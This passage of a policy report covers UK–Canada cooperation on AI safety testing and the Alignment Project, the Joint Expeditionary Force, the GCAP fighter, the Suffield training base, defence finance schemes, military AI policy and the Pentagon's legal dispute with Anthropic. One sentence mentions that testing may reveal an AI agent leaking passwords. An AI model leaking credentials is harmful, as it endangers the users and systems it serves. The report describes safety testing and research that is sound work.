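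The summary also mistakenly swaps the results for two models. Seah and colleagues found that high settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, hurt Model E but left Model F largely unaffected. The mistake does no harm here because both models are anonymous, but it is a reason for partners to exchange full results and not just summaries.

Canada translated tasks, judged runs and analysed the records of the cyber tests, but did not run any of the main tests. That fits the October statement, in which the governments speak of combining Canada's "AI research strengths" with British expertise in testing. A coordinated evaluation of a new frontier model would be harder to arrange. Anyone can download an open model, but a company would have to agree to give Canadian officials access to an unreleased one. The 2025 results also suggest that the two institutes should first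 agree on a set of problems if they want comparable findings, since the choice of problems affected the scores far more than the settings did.

### The Alignment Project

The institutes also fund outside research. The Canadian institute has pledged C$1 million to its British counterpart, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The money supports the Alignment Project, a fund the UK institute set up in July 2025 for research into keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend.

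By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, and the British government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The research draws on fields including cryptography, economics and cognitive science. Canada's share is only about 2%, but it connects Canada to a programme much larger than its own institute could afford. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the other backers. Their support funds more research, but it also means companies are helping to fund work on the safety of their own products.

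The project supports research into how to build safe AI agents, which joint testing can't replace. A test may reveal that an agent leaks passwords, but not how to build one that doesn't. In November, nine months after the first grants, the UK institute warned Burnham about the limits of current safety methods. This suggests that the need for such research had not shrunk, though basic research seldom produces results that quickly.

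### How much credit the Liverpool meeting deserves

Burnham and Carney met on 16 September, and their governments announced the renewed partnership 27 days later. The Canadian Prime Minister's office's readout of the meeting recorded an agreement to deepen cooperation on frontier technologies, including safe and responsible AI. The partnership deepens that cooperation and may have resulted from the meeting.

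The wording is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The governments' October phrase, "safe and responsible adoption of AI around the world", seems to echo Liverpool, but it also appears almost word for word in the ministers' statement of May 2024, and officials in both countries had been using it for years.

The October statement also lists recent steps by both governments. It mentions Burnham's speech at the UN and his plans for Britain's G20 presidency, Carney's signature on the Call for Control, a meeting of like-minded ministers that Solomon convened on 18 September, and the Five Eyes warning in June. It does not mention that the two prime ministers had met and discussed AI two days before Solomon's meeting. This may be because the governments introduced most of these as steps to advance *global* AI security, and a conversation between two leaders at a football ground does not really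 fit that description. Even so, officials rarely miss a chance to credit their own prime minister, and the drafters would probably have included the Liverpool meeting if they had seen it as the statement's starting point.

Most of the groundwork for the partnership was also in place before September. The institutes were already collaborating, Kendall had named Canada as a partner in April, and the agreement with Australia offered a model for a new one. The companies' warnings in early September would have given both governments a reason to act even if Carney had not gone to Liverpool.

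The meeting may have helped in smaller ways. Two departments can settle disagreements over a text faster when their prime ministers have just publicly said they want more cooperation, and Solomon's visit to London may have been easier to arrange. The partnership would most likely have come anyway, perhaps somewhat later. Drafts of the statement or the briefing notes for Solomon's trip would show whether officials had begun work before 16 September, but neither government appears to have released them.

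## The defence projects the leaders discussed

Canada had a different role in each defence project that came up around the Liverpool meeting. It had applied to join the Joint Expeditionary Force, was an observer in the Global Combat Air Programme, hosted the British Army's training base at Suffield, and backed a defence bank to which Britain had its own alternative. Canada could bargain over terms for the base and the bank, but it had to wait for the Force's existing members to decide on its application and had no vote in the air programme.

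### How the Joint Expeditionary Force works

General Sir David Richards, then the head of Britain's armed forces, set out the idea for the force in 2012. British troops had fought for years in Iraq and Afghanistan alongside several northern European armies, and commanders wanted to keep working together once those wars wound down. Britain, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Norway joined first, after the 2014 NATO summit in Wales. Finland and Sweden joined in 2017, years before they entered NATO, and Iceland followed in 2021. The headquarters is at Northwood, just outside London.

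The Joint Expeditionary Force has no permanent troops. Members lend forces for a particular exercise or operation, according to a brochure from the organisation (2024). Britain is the "framework nation", which means that it organises the activity and the others join.

Suppose a ship drags its anchor across a data cable in the Baltic and several governments suspect sabotage. All 32 NATO members would have to agree on a joint NATO response. In the JEF, Britain would consult the other nine members and could then start a patrol with as few as one of them. The rest could decline to take part but could not veto the patrol. Each participating government would decide, under its own law, what to send.

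The Joint Expeditionary Force (JEF) can act quickly, but membership guarantees little. The coalition rests on memoranda of understanding, the fuller of which dates from 2018, and has no equivalent of Article 5, the NATO treaty clause under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all. All ten members are in NATO and use its standards and doctrine when they work together. They see the JEF as a way to act early, in the grey area before Article 5 applies, though it can also support a NATO or UN operation. Dominican Republic Post's *Why does Canada want to join the Europe-led JEF military partnership?* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera explainer, puts the combined rapid-response forces at about 10,000 soldiers. They have not yet carried out a high-stakes mission.

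Canada already takes part in some JEF activities. It joined the coalition's exercise Tarassis in Latvia in autumn 2025, and Carney attended a virtual meeting of JEF leaders in March 2026 as a special invitee, according to the Canadian Prime Minister's office. As a full member, Canada would presumably have a regular place in consultations before an operation, in planning exercises, and in members' joint work on buying and making equipment. It would gain no promise of protection beyond the one it has from NATO.

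### The case for and against Canadian membership

Canada was among the first countries invited to join, in 2013, but it declined the following year. RUSI's *‘Oceans 11’*, a 2025 commentary by Ed Arnold and Robbie Boyd for the British defence think tank, explains that Canada later thought it could no longer join. Denmark was concerned about old Arctic rivalries with Canada, including over Hans Island, a rock between Greenland and Canada's Ellesmere Island. Arnold and Boyd thought these problems had eased, and that President Trump's demands that Canada become the 51st American state had reopened the question of Canadian membership.

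Much of the case for membership is geographical. If Canada joined, the JEF would include six of the eight members of the Arctic Council, all except Russia and the United States. Canada also leads NATO's multinational force in Latvia, a JEF member. Jablonski complains in *A Case for Canada in the JEF* that Canadian forces work alongside JEF members in the Baltic, the North Atlantic and the Arctic, while Canada remains outside the structure where those countries plan their responses.

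Europeans have their own reasons to want Canada in the JEF. In May, Smith (2026) collected the views of several experts in *Should Canada join the JEF?* Minna Ålander, an analyst in Stockholm, expected the United States to contribute less to NATO's defence plans, so northern Europe would need reinforcements and supplies from elsewhere across the Atlantic. Anisa Heritage, who teaches at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, thought British forces would benefit from Canada's surveillance, its bases and its soldiers' skill at fighting in extreme cold.

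Arnold and Boyd make two further arguments, neither of them convincing. They suggest that the JEF could be a stepping stone to closer European integration, as it was for Finland and Sweden on their way into NATO. But both countries applied to NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and would very likely have done so without the JEF. They also list Britain's "extended nuclear deterrence" among the benefits of belonging. JEF members have no obligation to send forces to help one another, so it is hard to see how membership alone could bring nuclear protection, which Canada already has through NATO.

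The main argument against Canadian membership is that Canada may not have much to send. Wilson made this argument in *Should Canada join the Joint Expeditionary Force?* in May 2025, when Canada was spending less than 1.4% of its GDP on defence. The army had about 70 main battle tanks, recruitment was poor, and reports suggested that as much as half of the military's equipment might be unserviceable. He worried that the existing members would let Canada in as a gesture, and that the coalition would become "a set of gang colours", admitting newcomers without regard for what they could do.

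His spending figure is out of date, since Carney told the JEF leaders in March 2026 that Canada was now investing 2% of GDP. But Heritage, who favours membership, pointed out that 2% was still well below the JEF average and that Canada lagged in modernising its forces. Higher spending also takes years to produce ships and trained crews. Klaus Dodds, a professor of geopolitics whom Smith also asked, wanted Canada invited immediately but thought it should become a full member only once Ottawa could guarantee to meet the operational requirements.

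Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, once had similar doubts. He said his department was concentrating on rebuilding the armed forces, and suggested that steps such as joining the JEF might have to wait. Jablonski disagreed because the threats could not be postponed. By September the government evidently agreed with him, or had at least decided that it could take such steps while rebuilding the forces.

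Britain is poorly placed to criticise other countries' military readiness. It spends about 2.6% of GDP on defence, against a NATO goal of 3.5% by 2035, and in 2025 the Commons defence committee found that it was "nowhere near" where it needed to be to defend itself and its allies.

Because contributions are voluntary, a badly equipped member can't hold up an operation, but it can make the coalition look stronger than it is. This seems to be the real danger in Wilson's argument. The risk is smaller with Canada than with a country that has no forces in the region. The benefits are probably modest too until Canada has more to contribute, since its troops can already join the exercises.

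### What became of the application

McGuinty met the JEF defence ministers at Keflavik Air Base in Iceland on 2 October, 16 days after Carney announced the application. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Statement from Defence Ministers of the Joint Expeditionary Force* (2026), the ministers "noted" the application and worked towards "a shared recommendation to JEF Leaders on Canadian membership". Noting an application commits a government to even less than welcoming it. The work on a shared recommendation suggests that the members want a common position before they admit another country, even though Britain can start an operation without everyone's consent.

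In November a Conservative MP, David Reed, asked the government what timetable it had agreed for finishing this work. Louise Sandher-Jones, the armed forces minister, gave no timetable and said the members would go on considering "Canada's future relationship with the JEF" (Allison, 2026, *Canada's bid to join JEF still under consideration*).

Sandher-Jones's word "relationship" is broader than "membership", the word the ministers had used in Iceland. She may have been careful not to speak for nine other governments, but her wording would also allow for something short of full membership. The JEF has had an "enhanced partnership" with Ukraine since 2025, and Ukrainian minehunters joined one of its main exercises this year. Canada applied to be a member, but it could accept a similar arrangement as a first stage, much as Dodds proposed.

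As of early December, Canada was still an applicant to the JEF. The next JEF leaders' summit, in Reykjavik in spring 2027, is the obvious occasion for a decision, but no minister has promised one by then.

### What an observer of the fighter programme gets

Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme in December 2022 to develop a fighter that could enter service by 2035. The three governments run it through a joint agency, which places contracts with a company called Edgewing. The UK Government's *Global Combat Air Programme Joint Statement* (2025) names BAE Systems of Britain, Leonardo of Italy and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement as Edgewing's owners. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-UK-Italy Trilateral Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2026) records that the agency signed contracts with Edgewing in April and July 2026.

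Canada became the first observer of the fighter jet programme on 21 July, Burnham's second day as prime minister. *New British prime minister gains early defense win with Canada fighter jet* (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026) presented this as a success for his government and described the programme as delayed. The success was more political than financial, because Canada contributed no money and ordered no aircraft.

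The four defence ministers agreed in National Defence's *QUADRILATERAL Joint Statement on Canada becoming an Observer to GCAP* (2026) that Canada would receive "enhanced insight" into the fighter programme's governance, the aircraft's intended capabilities, the division of industrial work, and the security rules for participants. The British defence ministry called this privileged access but said Canada would have no part in decisions, according to UK Defence Journal's *Canada joins GCAP fighter programme as observer nation*.

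| | Partner (Britain, Italy or Japan) | Observer (Canada) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Shares control of the programme | No role |
| Cost | Pays for development | Pays no fee |
| Information | Helps to produce the design | Learns about the programme through organised contacts with the partners |
| Industrial work | One of its companies co-owns Edgewing | No guaranteed share |
| Joining fully | Already a member | Would have to negotiate terms and a price |

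According to Grosswald's *Canada Joins GCAP as Its First Observer Nation*, Britain plans to spend £8.6 billion on GCAP over four years, and the July design contract with Edgewing is worth £4.6 billion.

It is less clear how much classified information Canada may see. Before the decision, Army Recognition's *Canada could join the GCAP sixth generation fighter program as an observer* cited a report in the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* that an observer could see selected classified information. The ministers' statement does not confirm this. *Canada pays no entry fee as observer* (2026), a report from the Canadian Press news agency, said that in August officials were still drafting an "observer arrangement" to set out how Canada would be involved. The programme had never had an observer, so there was no earlier arrangement to follow.

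Canada's defence department hopes that early involvement will help Canadian companies to shape the aircraft and win work on it. Canada's experience with the American F-35 suggests that early involvement usually costs money. Canada spent about $1 billion between 1997 and 2023 to take part in the F-35 programme before it had bought any jets. In return, every F-35 contains about $3.6 million worth of Canadian parts. The parts in fewer than 300 aircraft are therefore worth as much as Canada paid to take part, although that value is sales revenue, not profit.

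An observer pays nothing and has no claim to that kind of return. The partners are already awarding design work, so the longer Canada watches, the less will be left for it to share if it decides to join. But if it joined now, it would be paying for a delayed aircraft that it might never want. Watching for a year or two seems sensible, as long as ministers understand that it doesn't give Canada a place in the programme.

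### How the programme bears on Canada's F-35 order

Canada plans to buy 88 F-35s but has committed money for only 16. Carney's government began reviewing the other 72 in 2025, in response to President Trump's trade war. The first two aircraft reached the air force in late October 2026, and on 29 October McGuinty said the review was still going on, according to the same agency's *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase* (2026).

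The main alternative is to buy some F-35s along with the Gripen, a fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. *Ottawa eying larger fighter jet fleet of F-35s and Gripens* (Charron, 2026) cites industry sources who said a mixed fleet might have more than 88 jets. *If Canada picks the Gripen fighter, these local firms would help Saab* (Pugliese, 2026) reports that if Carney chose the Gripen, Saab would build it in Canada with several of the country's leading aerospace firms.

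The British, Italian and Japanese fighter isn't an alternative to the F-35 or the Gripen in this decision, because it won't be ready before 2035 and Canada needs new jets now. But Canada's choice now affects whether it will want the new fighter later. Air forces keep fighters for decades, so if Canada takes all 88 F-35s, it will have little reason to pay for another new type in the late 2030s. If it takes fewer, or fills part of the fleet with Gripens, it may need a more advanced aircraft around the time this one is due.

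The British journal calls observer status "a significant hedge" for Canada, which is fair as long as one remembers that Canada has committed little to it. Canada can also keep the F-35, because the partners are designing their aircraft to fly alongside it. Observer status may give Ottawa slightly more room in talks with Washington, but American negotiators know that Canada has not paid for a place.

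If Canada joined fully, it would still depend on foreign governments for its fighters, and on three rather than the current one, though it would have a say in their decisions. That could still be an improvement for a government that objects to American leverage.

### The training base at Suffield

The British Army has trained on the Alberta prairie since the early 1970s, at a Canadian base large enough for armoured units to manoeuvre and fire live ammunition. Its unit there is the British Army Training Unit Suffield (BATUS). Canada owns the base, so Britain needs Canada's consent for what it does there, unlike in the fighter programme.

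The two governments are negotiating what the office of the Prime Minister of Canada calls a "new permanent arrangement" to modernise the British Army Training Unit Suffield (BATUS). "Permanent" may only mean that the agreement would have no fixed end. Carney's office says the work, named the BATUS Future Project, will present Suffield as a place to develop and test new equipment as well as to train. It did not give the cost, say who would pay, or set a date for finishing the talks.

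A lasting agreement would make sense for both sides. An army is unlikely to build test ranges and workshops on land it might have to leave in a few years. Open land is also useful for testing long-range weapons and drones, which is difficult in a crowded country like Britain. Canada would keep a British presence and might also be able to use whatever Britain builds, though no published terms provide for this. The governments were still working towards the arrangement in September, and no later announcement of an agreement has been found.

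### The defence bank and the Multilateral Defence Mechanism

The Defence, Security and Resilience Bank, which Canada backs, would be owned by allied states and lend for defence. According to RUSI, the idea began partly as a proposal for a "JEF Bank". Arnold and Boyd promoted the idea in the commentary that also argued for Canadian membership. They saw the bank as a way for governments to pay for rearmament when their budgets could not grow fast enough. They wanted it open to all of Europe, including non-EU countries such as Britain and Norway, and to democracies elsewhere such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. They also wanted Britain to host it in the City of London.

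Britain instead backed the Multilateral Defence Mechanism. The two governments have published much less about what this would finance. Arnold and Boyd had criticised a 2025 British paper on joint defence finance because it did not clearly include Canada and seemed to them like an attempt to fund a pact between Britain and the EU. It is unclear whether the mechanism grew out of that paper, but discussions with Canada in 2026 suggest that Britain no longer had only the EU in mind.

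Governments that want to pool defence money can do it in two main ways:

- **They can borrow together.** A joint bank sells bonds and lends the money to its members, which spend it as they choose or on purposes the bank approves.
- **They can buy together.** A joint agency orders equipment for several countries at once, in the hope of a lower price, and the countries pay it back over time.

If the British scheme mostly bought equipment and the bank mostly lent, they could work well together. Latvia, for example, might borrow from the bank to pay for its share of air defence missiles that the scheme had ordered for five countries. If both sold bonds and lent to governments, they would compete for capital from the same finance ministries and for many of the same borrowers. Each might also be smaller and more expensive to run than a single institution.

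Since the NATO summit in Ankara, the official line has been that the two schemes are complementary. That could reflect a real division of labour, or it could be a diplomatic way for each government to keep its own scheme and avoid a public argument.

### How a state-owned bank borrows cheaply

A bank of this kind has paid-in capital, which the member states hand over at the start, and callable capital, which they promise to hand over later, but only if the bank can't pay its debts. The numbers in this example are invented.

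1. Ten states found a bank, and each subscribes £10 billion. Of this, each pays in £2 billion and promises the other £8 billion if the bank ever needs it. The bank now has £20 billion in cash and £80 billion in promises.
2. The bank borrows £60 billion by selling bonds. Investors can see that the promises are worth more than the whole debt, so they accept interest of 3%.
3. The bank lends out its £20 billion in cash and the £60 billion it has borrowed, £80 billion in all, at 3.5%. The extra half a point helps to cover its costs and losses.
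4. A member with weak credit, which would have to pay 5% if it sold its own bonds, borrows £10 billion from the bank. It pays £350 million a year in interest and saves £150 million.

Now suppose the bank loses £30 billion of what it has lent. The first £20 billion uses up the paid-in capital. That leaves the bank £10 billion short of what it owes, so it calls on its members for £1 billion each. If they all pay, the investors lose nothing. This is why investors will lend to the bank at an interest rate close to the one its strongest members pay.

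The weak member's net saving is less than £150 million a year, because borrowing the £2 billion it paid to join costs £100 million a year at 5% interest. That leaves it £50 million a year ahead in cash, and it owns a tenth of the bank. The £8 billion of callable capital costs nothing unless the bank calls for it, but it is a real risk.

### Why strong borrowers might join anyway

The main objection to such a bank is that states with good credit gain little from it. In the example, a member that can already borrow at 3% would lose £50 million a year by taking the same £10 billion loan at 3.5%. It would therefore borrow on its own, but it would still have to put £2 billion into the bank, at a cost of £60 million a year in interest, and stand ready to pay another £8 billion for other countries' debts.

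The bank depends most on the strongest states, which have the least financial reason to join. It can borrow at low rates because investors trust these states to pay if it calls on them. If only states that pay 5% to borrow joined, investors would trust their promises less and want a higher rate, and most of the saving would disappear.

A defence bank would be most likely to lose money if one of its borrowers were at war or close to it. The bank would then ask its other members to honour their promises, just when they would probably need the money for their own forces. Investors are bound to consider this before they lend at 3%.

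Supporters can reply that the point of the bank is security, and that a strong state may benefit from what a weaker ally buys. If a cheap loan lets a country on Russia's border buy air defences two years earlier, its allies are safer too. £60 million a year might be cheap compared with the cost of sending troops.

The strong member may not lose money. In the example, the bank collects £2.8 billion a year in interest and pays out £1.8 billion, leaving £1 billion before running costs and losses. The member's tenth of that would be £100 million, more than the £60 million it pays to finance its contribution, and the extra compensates it for guaranteeing other people's debts. Banks like this generally keep their profits as reserves, though, so the member would gain a more valuable stake rather than cash.

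A bank could help companies as well as governments. A small firm that makes missile parts may find commercial loans expensive or be refused them, even if its country has good credit. If the bank guaranteed loans to such firms, a country with good credit could benefit through its industry. This would depend on the rules the members agreed.

Arnold and Boyd also argued that states could count the capital they committed towards their NATO spending targets, and that this was the quickest way for Canada to reach 2% of GDP. Canada has since announced that it has reached 2%. The argument may return as governments try to reach 3.5%, but it is a poor reason to found a bank. The capital adds nothing to a country's defence until someone borrows against it and buys equipment. A government that counted both its capital and the equipment bought with the loan might also appear to be doing more than it was.

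The reply justifies a bank as a way of helping weaker allies, at some risk to the stronger ones, but it doesn't show that every member will save money. Canada can borrow cheaply on its own, so it presumably backs the bank more for the sake of its allies, its defence companies and closer ties with Europe than for the interest rate.

### Where the two finance schemes stood in December

A senior Canadian official confidently predicted the merger on the day of the Liverpool meeting, but no announcement of it has been found up to early December. The last position both governments had stated publicly was still the one from Ankara.

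A merger would end the competition for capital, and the merged bank could still have one department for lending and another for placing joint orders. The two governments would have to agree on where to put the headquarters, which countries could join, and how many votes each member would get for its money. They would also need to persuade other states with good credit to subscribe, because Britain and Canada could not provide all the capital for a bank meant to serve a whole alliance.

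## Military uses of AI in British and Canadian defence policy

Carney's office reported an agreement in Liverpool on "safe and responsible AI", but neither readout applied it to the armed forces. Each defence ministry already had a policy on AI, and the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy uses the same adjectives in its title, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible". Neither policy rules out weapons that select targets without a person approving each one. Ministers can change both policies without Parliament's approval.

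### Human control of weapons

The five principles of the British policy are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the reduction of bias and harm. It commits the UK to keeping nuclear weapons under human political control. For other weapons that identify, select and attack targets, it requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand.

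These two kinds of control differ in whether a person checks each target. Suppose a drone is searching for tanks. Under the first kind, the software marks a vehicle on a screen and an officer decides whether to fire. Under the second, the officer tells the drone to attack any armoured vehicles it finds inside a two-kilometre square for the next half hour. If the drone mistakes a farmer's tractor for an armoured vehicle, the officer can't correct it. The second kind may still be the only workable one against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

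In 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence turned the principles into detailed instructions for its staff, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. An AI ethics panel has also given the ministry expert advice, scrutiny and challenge since 2021, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The panel is only advisory, so the ministry largely checks itself.

One weakness in the ministry's instructions is that they require staff to monitor a system's performance in service "at an appropriate rate", which largely leaves whoever runs the project to decide how often. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the American think tank CSIS, explains that a system that tested well may fail six months later because the enemy has adapted or the surroundings have changed.

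In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026), who writes for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, objects more fundamentally that the technology itself sets autonomy against control, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*. That conflict would be hard to resolve with better procedures, because armies want AI largely for its speed, and an officer who has three seconds to approve a target isn't exercising much judgement.

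Canada's commitments are about as flexible as Britain's. Its 2017 defence policy promised to maintain "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force. Two years later, Justin Trudeau told his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. This goes further than Britain has ever gone, but the instruction did not bind the armed forces. The AI bill that died in January 2025 would not have restricted military AI either, because it exempted anything under the defence minister's control.

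Britain and Canada have both endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, which is the closest they have to a common position. Under the declaration, governments should test such systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. It is not binding, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

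### What Britain is building

The British Army's £2 billion AI programme is for training. In July 2026 the government signed a 15-year contract for it with Omnia Training, a consortium led by Raytheon UK. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI battle lab to prepare British Army for modern warfare* describes a "Combat Laboratory" that will combine simulation, live exercises and data analysis to show commanders patterns in how their troops perform. Up to 60,000 soldiers a year will use it, in formations of 100 to 50,000. The ministry announced the contract's value, the companies involved and the expected jobs, but did not explain in the announcement which AI models the system will use or who will own the data about the soldiers.

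In *The UK's £2bn AI 'Combat Laboratory' for the British Army*, Stanciuc (2026) questioned the government's use of the word "sovereign" because an American company's subsidiary leads the consortium and Germany's Rheinmetall takes nearly half. The criticism is fair for the contract as a whole, but the ministry applied the word only to the software of two smaller British members, Skyral and Cervus, and said that their intellectual property was under British control.

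In Estonia, the British Army tried a separate system called Asgard, which it says uses AI to help soldiers find targets and decide faster whether to strike them. Asgard is part of a "digital targeting web" that is supposed to connect sensors and weapons across the forces by 2027, at a cost of more than £1 billion. The government also set aside £5 billion over four years for drones and autonomous systems, as Singsit (2026) reported in *UK unveils long-delayed defence plan with £5bn drone investment*. These two programmes will test the promise of human involvement far more than the training contract will.

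Burnham's most openly military AI agreement is the declaration he signed with Ukraine's Zelenskyy in Kyiv in August. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which is public, calls for the "safe, responsible, and operationally decisive" use of defence AI. It promises joint work on models, data, computing power and assurance (checking that systems behave as they should). It includes safeguards on data, intellectual property and exports, but has no budget and no clause on human control of weapons. It also states that it creates no legal obligations.

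Britain gets access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform with footage from thousands of battlefield cameras and infrared sensors. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* calls Britain the first foreign partner to use it and names three British start-ups in pilot projects. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect bases from "protestors and hostile actors". Another is for low-power chips that could run drones and robots.

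Ukraine has already used the platform to train software that finds targets in drone video. Janes, a defence publisher, cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's figure that this software detects 70% of all targets in real time. That would be impressive for a system that handles more than 100,000 video streams a month, but the figure does not include how often the software marks something that isn't a target, which matters more for human control.

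The leaders allowed the results to be shared with "trusted allies and partners" if both agree. Canada would be an obvious candidate, but neither readout from Liverpool mentioned the idea.

Six days after the Liverpool meeting, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States "to protect our critical national infrastructure". According to *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership* (Stan, 2026), he gave no further detail in the speech. No text or budget has become public since. The stated purpose suggests the partnership is mainly about defending power stations, hospitals and networks from attack, and it may not involve weapons at all.

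### Canada's plans and the joint projects

Canada's defence department published an AI strategy in 2024 that aimed to make the forces "AI-enabled" by 2030. The department admitted that the forces were not yet ready to adopt AI, partly because each command was working on it separately. Britain is much further along, as its army has already tried AI in targeting.

Much less is publicly known about who supplies AI to the Canadian forces. Cohere is the obvious domestic candidate, but its 2025 memorandum with the government was about the public service. A company that helps officials summarise documents may not be ready or willing to help commanders choose targets.

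Canada may also acquire military AI through projects it shares with Britain. For years, British descriptions of the new fighter have included software that takes over some of a busy pilot's work and uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside it. As observers, Canadian officials could ask how much the fighter will do without its pilot, but they have no vote on that decision.

Carney's office has mentioned only "cutting-edge technology" at Suffield. Canada's defence department invited companies there in 2024 to test ways of detecting and stopping drones, a task that often relies on AI to tell a drone from a bird. More such tests seem likely under the new arrangement, but neither government has announced any AI trials as part of it.

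### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Since both countries rely on American models, it matters whether a supplier may limit how armed forces use its product. Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have been in court over this since March 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts that neither side contested. The company let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

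In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. The company refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March.

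Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argued for the government that a supplier must not constrain the military beyond what the law does. He warned that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation, and said it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. He was also alarmed that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the department on similar grounds. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but thinks commanders face too much uncertainty if a supplier they rely on keeps control over lawful uses.

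Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyers added that a real saboteur would have accepted the terms quietly.

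The claim about disabling Claude did badly in court. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems at odds with treating Anthropic as a dangerous supplier. His worry about approvals was better founded. By his account, Anthropic had suggested in December that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits, and no army would want to depend on such a call during an attack.

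Anthropic has better grounds for its limit on autonomous weapons than for its limit on surveillance. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails, so Anthropic has good reason to say that its model shouldn't fire weapons by itself. Legislators should decide whether surveillance law is out of date, and a company has no special authority on that question, though it can still decline to take part in surveillance.

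Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive |
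| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The government excluded it for refusing a contract term |
| Advance notice | Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court's opinion. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that the company might have no hidden switch, but said it could still change Claude's behaviour when training each new version, and that the department could not keep using old models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly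 enforced its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Neither court held that Anthropic broke the law by setting limits, and the department was always free to buy from another supplier. The courts disagreed about whether the department could also label the company a security risk and bar other contractors from using its products in their work for the department. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

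The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case. Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

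### What the dispute means for Britain and Canada

The American designation doesn't bind the British or Canadian government, so both can keep buying Claude, but it does affect their defence companies. Contractors cannot use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work while the designation stands, and this presumably includes the Canadian firms that make F-35 parts under American contracts. A company that works for both the Canadian and American governments might find it easiest to stop using Claude altogether.

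The limits that Anthropic fought for would also protect Britons and Canadians less than they protect Americans. As worded, the surveillance clause in the Pentagon contract covers only Americans, so the Pentagon could have used Claude for mass surveillance of people in Britain or Canada without breaching it, although other laws might have prevented this.

If American suppliers accept "any lawful use" from every military customer, the buyer's law and policy become the only limits. British and Canadian forces must obey the laws of war, which prohibit attacks on civilians but contain no explicit rule that a person must approve each strike. Human control would then depend on the policy terms "context-appropriate" and "appropriate" involvement, which a minister under time pressure could interpret loosely. Each country's parliament could fix this by setting a minimum standard in law, which would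 also mean the two countries didn't have to rely on a foreign company to restrict how its AI is used.

If suppliers keep their limits, Britain and Canada have less power to resist them than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon had a contract worth up to $200 million, several rival suppliers at home, and a law it could threaten to use. Ottawa has none of these advantages over an American company. For much the same reason, the Big Innovation Centre's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026), a collection of expert evidence, treats private or foreign ownership of computing and cloud services as a weakness in Britain's defences.

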